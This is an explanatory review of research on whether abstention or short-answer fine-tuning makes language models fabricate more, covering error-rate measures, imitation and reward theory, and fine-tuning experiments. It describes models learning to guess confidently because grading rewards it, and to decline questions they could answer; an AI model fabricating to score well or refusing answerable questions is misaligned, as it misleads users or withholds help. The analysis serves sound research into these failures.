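# Whether training language models to abstain or answer briefly increases fabrication elsewhere

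## The claim and how fabrication is counted

Fabrication is false content that a language model presents as fact. One way developers try to reduce it is by training models to say "I don't know" or to refuse certain questions. They also train models to answer in a few words or in a fixed format, usually for practical reasons. The claim examined here is that either kind of training makes models state more falsehoods in outputs that the training did not target.

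Most papers call fabrication "hallucination", but their definitions vary. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for plausible but false statements. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo" when a user asks a year later where the latest Summer Olympics took place. That answer is wrong, but it is not a hallucination under the narrower definition because it is consistent with the training data.

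### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The text has no labels marking it true or false. The model sees only examples of fluent writing, and it picks up facts from them. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls everything after pretraining "post-training".

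The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers pair example prompts with the responses the model should give and train it to imitate them. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a factual example teaches both a manner of answering (when to answer, how much detail to give, how confident to sound) and a set of factual claims, which the model has to produce whether or not it learned them in pretraining. Much of the disagreement about side effects is over which of these two lessons causes the harm.

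In preference training, people or another model standing in for them compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Kalai and colleagues credit such methods with reducing some false output, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or a second model scores each one, and training shifts the model towards responses that scored well. Many preference methods also use reinforcement learning, with a score that predicts what people would prefer. The usual scheme for short factual questions gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a scheme that gives the point for either a right answer or an open admission of uncertainty. In *Rewarding Intellectual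 Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the size of the reward for "I don't know" controlled the trade-off between accuracy and fewer wrong answers.

### Why train abstention and short answers

An abstention is a response that declines because the model lacks the knowledge or the question has no answer. Refusal is the wider term, and takes in declining because of a rule against the topic. (Usage varies here as well: Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, call both of these abstention.)

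The case for abstention is that a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, compares abstaining to a physician referring a patient to a specialist when the evidence is thin. In the common SFT recipe, developers test the model on a set of questions. They then fine-tune it on those questions, with the correct answer as the target where the model was right and "I don't know" where it was wrong. The aim is to make the model abstain beyond its knowledge boundary, the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot.

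Short answers are also easier to grade than long ones, which can contain dozens of separate claims. For this reason, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) built its SimpleQA test from 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. Short answers are cheaper too, since the cost of running a model rises with the amount of text it writes, as *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) notes when comparing models' running costs. A fixed format also lets software find the answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) had its models put the briefest possible answer between one pair of tags and the word "sure" or "unsure" between another. Responses with incorrect tags earned no reward for correctness.

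### Three claims that need separate evidence

The general claim bundles together three more specific ones:

- Training a model to abstain raises fabrication elsewhere.
- Training a model on short answers or a fixed format raises fabrication elsewhere.
- Training a model on unfamiliar facts raises fabrication elsewhere.

An unfamiliar fact is one that the pretrained model lacks, and an unfamiliar example is a fine-tuning example whose correct response needs such a fact. The claim about unfamiliar facts is the best studied of the three. Becker and colleagues cite four earlier papers, from 2024 to 2026, as establishing that unfamiliar examples drive fabrication. Writers often cite that work to support the claims about abstention and short answers. Wen and colleagues come close to this in their paragraph on concerns about SFT for abstention, which moves directly from studies of wrongful refusals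 to studies of fine-tuning on facts that were absent from pretraining.

The inference is weak because a training example whose target is "I don't know" contains no unfamiliar fact, and unfamiliar facts are what the cited experiments varied. According to the same paragraph of the survey, one of those research teams proposed relabelling unfamiliar examples with "I don't know" as a remedy, which if anything counts in favour of abstention training.

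The effect of short answers is harder to isolate. Many sets of short training answers consist of trivia, which includes many facts a given model may not know. If a model fabricates more after training on such a set, the cause could be the brevity, the unfamiliar facts, or both. Distinguishing these requires an experiment that changes the length or format of the answers while keeping the facts the same.

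"Elsewhere" can also mean several things. The nearest case is questions of the trained kind that the model still answers. Three cases are further from the training: other subjects (training on geography, testing on medicine), other types of question (training on ordinary trivia, testing on things that do not exist) and longer outputs such as a biography. Spillover is a change in behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training.

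Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the rest by default. An and Xu trained on fill-in-the-blank questions and then tested on trivia, search-engine queries and science exam questions as well. That is a fair test of other subjects, but all of the questions want short answers. Wei and colleagues left it open whether accuracy on short questions goes with accuracy in long responses. Willingness to answer certainly differs between the two. Bang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, declined 83% of short factual questions but only 23% of requests for a paragraph or more. (The longer requests avoided the most obscure topics, which probably explains part of the gap.)

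### Damaged recall, guessing and the false "I don't know"

After training, a model can fail on a factual question in three ways. In damaged recall, the model gives a wrong answer to a question it used to answer correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), for example, reports that accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones. In guessing, the model never learned the fact but answers anyway. In a false "I don't know", the model has learned the fact but declines to answer. This last failure makes the model less useful, but it doesn't count as fabrication here because it adds no false claim about the subject.

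An and Xu sort outcomes with a table like this one. This version adds the cell labels and fills in the entry for unknown questions answered correctly, which they leave blank.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known question** | Recall intact | Damaged recall | False "I don't know" |
| **Unknown question** | Lucky guess, or a fact learned in training | Guessing | Proper abstention |

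The results depend heavily on how researchers fill in the left-hand column. An and Xu call a question known if the model answered it correctly before training and unknown if it answered wrongly. A lucky guess before training therefore counts as knowledge, and if the model gets that question wrong afterwards, training appears to have damaged its recall. Every question in the bottom row already received a wrong answer before training, so the number of wrong answers there can fall but cannot rise. To detect new guessing, researchers need questions that the original model declined to answer.

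It also helps to ask the same questions twice, once with abstention allowed and once with an answer required, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does. If a model abstains and then gives the right answer when one is required, it still has the fact.

### Two error rates

Researchers often report only totals, and then everything depends on the denominator. Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *N* the number of questions asked. Şenol sets out both of the usual measures:

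- overall error rate = *W* / *N*
- error rate among attempts = *W* / (*C* + *W*)

The overall error rate equals the error rate among attempted questions multiplied by coverage, the share of questions the model tries to answer. A model can therefore lower its overall error rate just by answering fewer questions.

Take an invented case of 100 questions, put to a model before and after abstention training.

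| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Overall error rate | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 40/90 = 44.4% |
| After | 32 | 28 | 40 | 28% | 28/60 = 46.7% |

The overall error rate fell by twelve points, but the error rate among attempts rose. Someone who looked only at the error rate among attempts might conclude that the training made the model fabricate more.

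The error rate among attempted questions can rise without any new fabrication. Suppose the model stopped answering 30 questions, 18 that it used to get right and 12 that it used to get wrong, and gave the same answers as before to the other 60. The rate would rise because the model had been wrong on 40% of the dropped questions, compared with 44.4% of everything it attempted. In general, dropping questions raises the error rate among attempts whenever the model's error rate on the dropped questions was below its average. A small change in which questions are dropped can reverse the result. Had the model dropped 14 wrong answers and 16 right ones, the rate would have fallen to 43.3%.

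Models trained to abstain could realistically drop easy questions. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found that such models turn down questions that other models answer correctly. This is not inevitable, though. After the reinforcement learning in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the model abstained on 55.2% of one set of questions, mostly ones it would have got wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

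The same totals can also hide real harm. Suppose the model did not know the answers to the ten questions it declined before training, so it started with 50 known and 50 unknown questions. Both histories below end with 32 right answers, 28 wrong answers and 40 abstentions.

| Outcome after training | Questions dropped, nothing else changed | Some recall damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Known, answered correctly | 32 | 32 |
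| Known, answered wrongly | 0 | 8 |
| Known, abstained | 18 | 10 |
| Unknown, answered wrongly | 28 | 20 |
| Unknown, abstained | 22 | 30 |

In the right-hand column, the model now gives false answers to eight questions it used to get right, and the totals hide this because it also abstains more often on questions it doesn't know the answer to. Neither error rate distinguishes the two histories, but a question-by-question comparison does. The most useful studies here are therefore those that track individual questions before and after training.

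### Reading the published figures

The two rates can also rank real models in opposite orders. In SimpleQA's 2024 results, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, gave wrong answers to 19.6% of all questions, and OpenAI's o1-preview to 48.1%. But Haiku declined to answer three quarters of the questions. Among the questions each model attempted, Haiku was wrong 79.4% of the time and o1-preview 53.0%.

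"Hallucination rate" can mean either measure. OpenAI and Şenol use it for the overall error rate, while Bang and colleagues count only attempted questions. Jackson and colleagues use a third measure, dividing wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions. By that measure, the invented model above improves from 80% to 41%. A paper could therefore report the same training run as a large improvement, a moderate one or a slight deterioration, depending on the measure it used.

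Papers also differ on what counts as an attempt. Wei and colleagues count a wrong answer as wrong even if the model hedges it. An and Xu treat any answer tagged "unsure" as an abstention, so a false answer with that tag is not counted in either error rate. Some responses both decline and fabricate. Thakur and colleagues asked models about copper horse armor, an item added to the game *Minecraft* after the cut-off date of the documents supplied to the models. One model replied that no such item existed, so the item would give 0 armor points. Thakur and colleagues count these denials separately from abstentions, and some of their findings changed when they recounted the denials as abstentions.

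A long response can mix true and false claims, so researchers usually split it into separate claims and check each one. Length then affects the measurement, which matters most when testing the effect of short answers. A biography with 6 false claims out of 30 contains more falsehoods than one with 2 out of 5, but has half the error rate (20% against 40%). Bang and colleagues warn that the share of supported claims, taken alone, can favour a model that writes very little, so they also measure how many supported claims a response contains, up to a target of 32.

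Refusals can distort such scores too. Becker and colleagues counted each refusal as fully supported in their score. When they removed from the training responses claims that the base model could not recall, the score on 500 requested biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4. Among the biographies the model wrote, the share of supported claims rose less, from 36.0% to 56.2%. The model had declined 252 of the 500 requests, and its total of supported claims had dropped from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more conservative response policy and warn against reading it as a sign that the model writes more factually while covering as much.

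## Theory: what imitation and scoring teach a model to do when it does not know

In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates a demonstrator who chose each answer using their own knowledge. The model may know more or less than the demonstrator, and several arguments about fabrication start from this mismatch. Others start from scoring, and concern when a guess scores higher than "I don't know". These arguments are all about guessing, so damaged recall needs a different explanation, such as new facts interfering with how a model stores old ones.

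### Copying someone who knows more, or less

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Leo Gao, 2021) describes the problem for behaviour cloning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded human choices. Gao's example is the choice between acting and asking a question first. Someone who knows a lot rarely needs to ask. A model that copies this person will ask just as rarely, even though it lacks the person's knowledge. It has to guess, and it acts on the guess as confidently as the person acted on the fact.

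In symbols, let *h* be the information that only the demonstrator had and *x* the response. A model that cannot see *h* learns the average

P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*), summed over all possible values of *h*.

Drawing a response from this average is equivalent to picking a value of *h* at random, weighted by how likely it seems, and then responding like someone who knows *h* is true.

In an invented example, demonstrators answer 1,000 questions about people's birthdays, giving the right date for 950 and writing "I don't know" for 50. The model knows 300 of the 950 dates and cannot tell which of the other 700 questions the demonstrators were unable to answer. If it imitated them perfectly, it would abstain on about 50 of those 700 and make up dates for the other 650, about two of which would be right.

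When the model knows more than the demonstrators, imitation teaches it to withhold answers it knows. If the demonstrators knew 300 dates and the model knows 950, it learns to say "I don't know" to about 650 questions it could have answered. Gao considered this less dangerous than fabrication, and pointed out that a model could show both faults at once in different subjects.

Gao also argued that the problem can arise even when the model and the person it copies have the same information. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than that person, for example, will use a calculator too rarely. The model's output also doesn't show which statements are based on guesses. Gao expected the problem to persist in models more capable than people, since imitation never rewards a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy.

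Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, found a second error that follows from the first. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, but not told where the prize is, picks each box half the time, which is reasonable. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, when the correct probability is still one half. The opened box held the prize in every training record, so the model treats its own pick as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions, which carry no information about facts settled beforehand.

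This is relevant to long answers, although the example involves a single choice. A model that invents a birthplace in the first line of a biography may then treat it as established and add a local school to match, so one guess could lead to several false claims.

### The argument applied to fine-tuning

OpenAI (2022) made this argument briefly when it introduced ChatGPT. It said the model gives false answers partly because supervised training misleads it, since the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the demonstrator knows. It also said that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

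John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, developed the point in a 2023 lecture. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a procedure for reading answers off the graph. A training example might ask for the genre of *Star Wars*, with "sci-fi" as the answer. If that fact is already in the graph, the example teaches the model to output what it has stored. Another example might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the answer, *Solo*, is missing from the graph, the example teaches the model to make something up, even though the answer it is trained on is true.

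The same problem arises when another model writes the training answers, as with Stanford's Alpaca. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on a larger one's answers would fabricate more, because it learns to give answers only the larger model knew. He proposed using supervised examples to teach the model how to express uncertainty or challenge a false premise, then reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

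Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and distinguished two things a model may learn when it lacks the answer to a training question. It may memorise that question and answer, which does little harm, or it may learn something general, and the only general lesson available is to produce an answer whether or not it has one. Goldberg adds that copying a stronger model can also teach a weaker one to abstain on questions it could answer, if the stronger model declined them.

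One commenter on Goldberg's post objected, citing OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which reported fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model or after further reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. The comparison also doesn't address Goldberg's argument, which is limited to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. The paper counted hallucinations on tasks such as summarisation, where the facts are in the supplied text.

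The second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that Schulman's picture assumes fine-tuning leaves the graph of facts unchanged. If training updates the whole network, it may add *Solo* to the graph, and the model would then be right the next time someone asks about that film. Whether the model also learns to guess about other films depends on how much it memorises and how much it generalises, and the argument alone cannot settle this.

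### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, made the general lesson precise. For a familiar training question, the pretrained model already has an association between question and answer, and fine-tuning can build on it. For an unfamiliar one there is little to build on. The model can still lower its loss, the penalty that training minimises, by learning what sort of response usually goes with unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call the best such response a "blind guess":

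P_unf(*y*) = argmin over *P* of Σ L(*P*(*y*), *s*ᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples.

Here *P* is a probability distribution over responses *y*, *s*ᵢ is the target or reward attached to example *i*, and L is the loss. The loss does not include the question, so the same distribution applies to every unfamiliar question. They hypothesize that the model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and defaults to it when later given an unfamiliar question.

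In SFT the loss on an example is −log *P*(target). If response *y* is the target in *n_y* of *n* unfamiliar examples, the total loss on them is −Σ *n_y* log *P*(*y*). Let *q*(*y*) = *n_y*/*n* be the share of targets equal to *y*. The average loss is the entropy of *q*, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *P* from *q*, which is zero when *P* = *q* and positive otherwise. The blind guess is therefore the mix of targets in the unfamiliar examples.

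The result depends entirely on the targets. The figures below are for an invented set of 1,000 unfamiliar questions, each with a different name as its answer.

| Targets for the unfamiliar questions | Blind guess | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 names | A name, each with probability 1/1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 "I don't know" | "I don't know" every time | 0 |
| 700 names, 300 "I don't know" | "I don't know" 30% of the time, otherwise a name | 5.2 |

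The first row is Schulman's case, in which true but unfamiliar answers teach the model to produce names. In the second row, the same questions teach it to abstain. In the third, it abstains at a fixed rate, regardless of how likely it is to be right on a particular question. The effect of training therefore depends on which questions have "I don't know" as their target, as well as how many do, and assigning those targets at random teaches the model to abstain at random. Kang and colleagues' tests on trivia questions matched the predictions in all three cases.

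They also ran a test without abstention. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In a second version, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions stayed even. When tested on new questions, the first model came closer to choosing evenly among the four letters as the material became less familiar, while the second came closer to splitting its choices between B and C. Both still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions. The two models differed only in the answers they were trained to give to unfamiliar questions, so this is good evidence that those answers determine what a model falls back on when it does not know.

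Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar fallback in networks with no pretraining on general text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards the best constant answer, the one that minimises the loss for a network that ignores its input. They propose that inputs unlike the training data produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output is dominated by the network's fixed terms, which come close to the best constant answer. There were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. The fallback in these networks reflects all the training data, whereas in a fine-tuned language model, as Kang and colleagues point out, it reflects only the unfamiliar examples.

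The blind guess is a simplification, because a model is seldom completely ignorant. A model asked about an obscure Norwegian composer can at least guess a Norwegian birthplace. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions and leaves partial familiarity open. Yet their multiple-choice experiments with SFT counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%, a threshold that includes partly familiar questions. They also trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, so their results do not address the objection about updating the whole network.

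### When a guess pays

In reinforcement learning there is no target to copy, and the blind guess becomes whichever response earns the most reward on average over the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its average reward is

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3.

The reward for abstaining was either 0 or −3. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of 5*p* − 3. If abstaining earns 0, guessing is better only when *p* is above 0.6. If abstaining earns −3, guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right.

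| Chance of being right | Average reward for guessing | Better choice if abstaining earns 0 | Better choice if abstaining earns −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.75 | Abstain | Guess |
| 25% | −1.75 | Abstain | Guess |
| 60% | 0 | No difference | Guess |
| 90% | +1.5 | Guess | Guess |

A random guess among four letters is right 25% of the time, so the calculation predicts that a model will abstain under the first scheme and guess at random under the second. The trained models moved towards those responses as questions became less familiar.

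Gao, Schulman and Goldberg share the hope that reinforcement learning will push models towards matching their confidence to their accuracy. Gao argued that it does so because overconfidence lowers reward. That is true only if a wrong answer earns less than an abstention. When an abstention scores −3, the same training method teaches the model to guess at everything.

The calculation also suggests that a model gives false "I don't know" answers, declining questions it should attempt, because it cannot tell which unfamiliar questions it is likely to get right. Suppose it has a 65% chance of being right on half of them and a 5% chance on the other half, but cannot tell the halves apart. Its average chance is 35%, so guessing earns −1.25 on average and the best policy is to abstain on everything. A model that could tell the halves apart would answer the first half and earn an average of +0.25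 per question.

Scores can also be wrong. Developers often score long answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict the score, and it too can lack the relevant knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the reward model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. Reinforcement learning with such a model would reward fabrication.

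To fix this, they trained the reward model on responses written by its own pretrained model, since responses on subjects unfamiliar to both would mostly be false and get low scores. In tests on biographies and on plots of books and films, this led to far fewer false claims than training the reward model on output from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and about as many true ones. So a scoring scheme meant to penalise errors may still reward them, depending on how familiar the scorer is with the subject.

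### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare models. These tests usually give one point for a right answer and none otherwise, so an answer's expected score is the probability that it is correct. Some answer must have a probability above zero, and abstaining always scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

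Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, under which an abstention may still score below a passable answer that contains falsehoods.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then pays when

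*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) Kang and colleagues' scheme with abstentions at 0 is the same rule with *t* = 0.6 and all the scores doubled.

Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of established tests because, they argue, the few tests that already penalise fabrication cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. They argue that a model with a search engine would still have reason to guess, because searches sometimes fail and the grading favours a guess when they do. In response to the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary, they say that stating one at least gives everyone the same target. They concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories that ignore hedged answers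 and the size of errors, but they consider three categories better than two.

Another difficulty is that the proof concerns the best strategy for someone taking a test, while a model's weights change only through training. The proof applies closely to training if developers use right-or-wrong scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. If they only use test scores to choose between finished models, the pressure to guess is weaker and harder to measure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this pressure exists, but they ran no experiment comparing models trained under the two kinds of grading. The best direct support comes from Kang and colleagues' pair of reward schemes, and the scheme that favoured guessing penalised abstention as heavily as error.

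In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining alone, without any grading, produces errors on arbitrary facts, even when the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they occur. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. A fine-tuned model can abstain, so its errors are not inevitable, but some of its fabrication may be left over from the base model.

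### Predictions for abstention training and short answers

None of these papers set out to predict spillover from abstention training or short answers. The two predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

**Abstention should transfer only to questions that the model treats as similar to those it was trained on.** Training on "I don't know" targets changes the model's fallback for unfamiliar questions of that kind. Kang and colleagues tested their account on new questions from the same source as the training questions, and their formula does not cover other kinds of requests. A model trained to abstain on trivia may therefore keep inventing details in biographies at the same rate, but the theory gives no reason for that rate to rise.

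The prediction's weak point is its notion of similarity, because a model could learn to abstain based on several cues. It might learn to abstain when it lacks an answer, as intended, or it might link abstention to a topic or a form of words. Goldberg warns, for example, that a model could learn never to answer questions about people. To test the prediction fairly, researchers would have to fix a measure of similarity before looking at the results. Otherwise they could explain any failure to transfer by declaring the questions dissimilar.

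Two results would count against this prediction. The first is abstention spreading as strongly to prompts that score low on the chosen measure as to those that score high, which would mean the limit on transfer is wrong. The 2023 work on image networks gives some reason to expect this, since those networks drifted towards a constant answer on inputs far from their training data. The second is a rise in false answers on other kinds of prompt, which would support the general claim about abstention training. This rise should be measured against a copy of the model trained on the same questions without the "I don't know" examples, and the true answers in both training sets should be familiar to the model.

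That last condition matters because a mixed training set could cause the rise in another way. If a developer labels unfamiliar geography questions "I don't know" but keeps true, unfamiliar answers on the medical questions, the model may learn to abstain on geography and guess on medicine. The medical answers would cause the extra guessing, but readers of a study that reported only the geography labels would wrongly attribute it to those labels.

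**Short targets that never hedge should teach guessing, if some of the questions are unfamiliar.** When every unfamiliar question has a bare name as its target, the model's blind guess is a bare name, so it should start to answer confidently questions that the original model declined. This supports part of the claim about short answers, but it doesn't show that brevity is the cause. Long targets that never hedge should teach guessing too, and "I don't know" is also a short answer. If the theory is right, the rate of guessing depends on how many of the unfamiliar examples have answers as targets, regardless of the answers' length.

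Shorter targets could even reduce fabrication in long responses. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with Bridget Driscoll, the first recorded pedestrian killed by a car in Great Britain. Training on a biography that includes her birthplace and home teaches a model to give other people's biographies the same kinds of details, even when it doesn't know them, while training on a one-line answer that mentions only the accident teaches it to leave them out.

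The prediction would fail if a model trained on short, unhedged answers to unfamiliar questions still abstained where it had before. It would also fail if guessing rose just as much after researchers replaced those answers with "I don't know", since that would suggest the short format itself causes guessing. Brevity would be a separate cause if short training answers produced more guessing than long ones that stated the same facts with the same confidence.

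If a training set contains only familiar facts, the sum in the blind-guess formula has no terms, so the formula predicts nothing. Schulman's account implies that such a set should be safe, because every example teaches the model to report what it has stored. If guessing rose after short-answer training on familiar facts alone, that would be evidence for an effect that neither account explains.

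## Experiments that fine-tune models on unfamiliar facts

The imitation argument concerns questions that a model never had the facts to answer. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model lose facts it already had, and most experiments on such training measure this loss.

### Sorting questions by how well the model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and tested closed-book question answering, in which a model answers factual questions from its own parameters with no documents supplied. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a set generated from the Wikidata database, and had short answers. ("Where is Paris located?" has the answer "France".)

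To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely next word, and 16 more answers generated with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Top answers that were right | Random answers that were right | Share of questions |
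|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten | Any number | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | One to nine | Any number | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least one | 17% |
| Unknown | None | None | 36% |

Because the model answers each question 170 times, few facts it has stored should be labeled Unknown. After fine-tuning, models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, which supports the label. WeaklyKnown is less reliable, because one lucky guess among 160 random answers is enough to put a question in that category.

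Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size, with the share of Unknown questions ranging from none to all. They trained the model on each set for up to 50 epochs (passes through the set), by which time it reproduced every training answer. The test questions were all new, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues treated a fall in accuracy on these questions as a rise in fabrication.

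### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The model took much longer to learn the Unknown answers than the others. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. When half the training set was Unknown, this accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

A training set with more Unknown examples has fewer known ones, which could lower accuracy by itself. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained models on the rest. When accuracy peaked during training, removing these examples made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained with Unknown examples did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

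They also fitted a formula to the results from every epoch of every run:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of Known examples that the model has learned, and *U* is the same share for Unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For a training set that is half Unknown, it implies that learning the Unknown half lowers accuracy by about 4 points, close to the 4.2-point drop described above. The fit uses successive epochs of the same run, which resemble each other, so it is weaker evidence than a fit to the same number of separate experiments. It also cannot separate the effect of Unknown examples from that of long training, but a comparison with the runs without Unknown examples can, because those runs lasted just as long and lost little accuracy.

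Training on Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on seven types of question that were absent from training, though the effect was only about a third as large (a coefficient of −3.0). For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can make it less accurate about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without knowledge, as the imitation account predicts.

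Four more training sets, each drawn from a single category, directly show the damage to recall. The table gives accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, which the original model had answered correctly under every prompt.

| Training examples | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% | 73.5% |
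| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

All four models practised the same kind of short answer for the same number of epochs. The model trained on Unknown examples lost 40 points, while the one trained on HighlyKnown examples lost 0.3. This is good evidence that the unfamiliar facts did the damage and that the short format did not. (The best training set overall was MaybeKnown, because it also improved accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions.)

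Finally, Gekhman and colleagues took the half-and-half set and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". They report accuracy among attempted questions and the share attempted, which together give these shares of all test questions:

| Target for Unknown examples | Stage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
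| "I don't know" | Peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling prevented the late rise in errors, and the error rate among attempts stayed at 38.2%. The model also gave fewer right answers, so it must have declined some questions it could have answered. The test covered only the kind of question used in training, and all these experiments used a single model.

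### What happens when every training fact is familiar

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeats the main experiment on three open models. It counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. The results therefore measure damaged recall, and a model that started guessing at questions it could never answer would not score worse.

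Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four types, including the country a place is in and the language of a written work. They tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts of the same types.

In the first epoch or two, the model picked up the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78.0% as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed high throughout and ended at 95.8%.

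Kaplan and colleagues ran this control for another purpose, but it is also relevant to the claim about short answers. The model trained only on known facts was trained on the same kind of brief answers, with no hedging or "I don't know", and it retained its well-known facts. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, behaved similarly. They scored 95–97% on held-out facts after training on known facts alone, and 85–86% when the training included new ones.

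The control did less well on facts that the model barely knew. Accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown facts started at about 15–17% and fell to 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Training on the mixed set left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on well-stored facts strengthens a way of retrieving them that works poorly for weakly stored ones. So short-answer training on familiar facts can reduce recall of facts that a model barely knows. It is unclear whether brevity contributes, because the experiment didn't train any model on the same facts with longer answers.

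New knowledge lowered accuracy most on facts in the middle category, MaybeKnown. Accuracy on these facts fell from about 64% to 43% with the mixed set, but only to about 60% with known facts alone.

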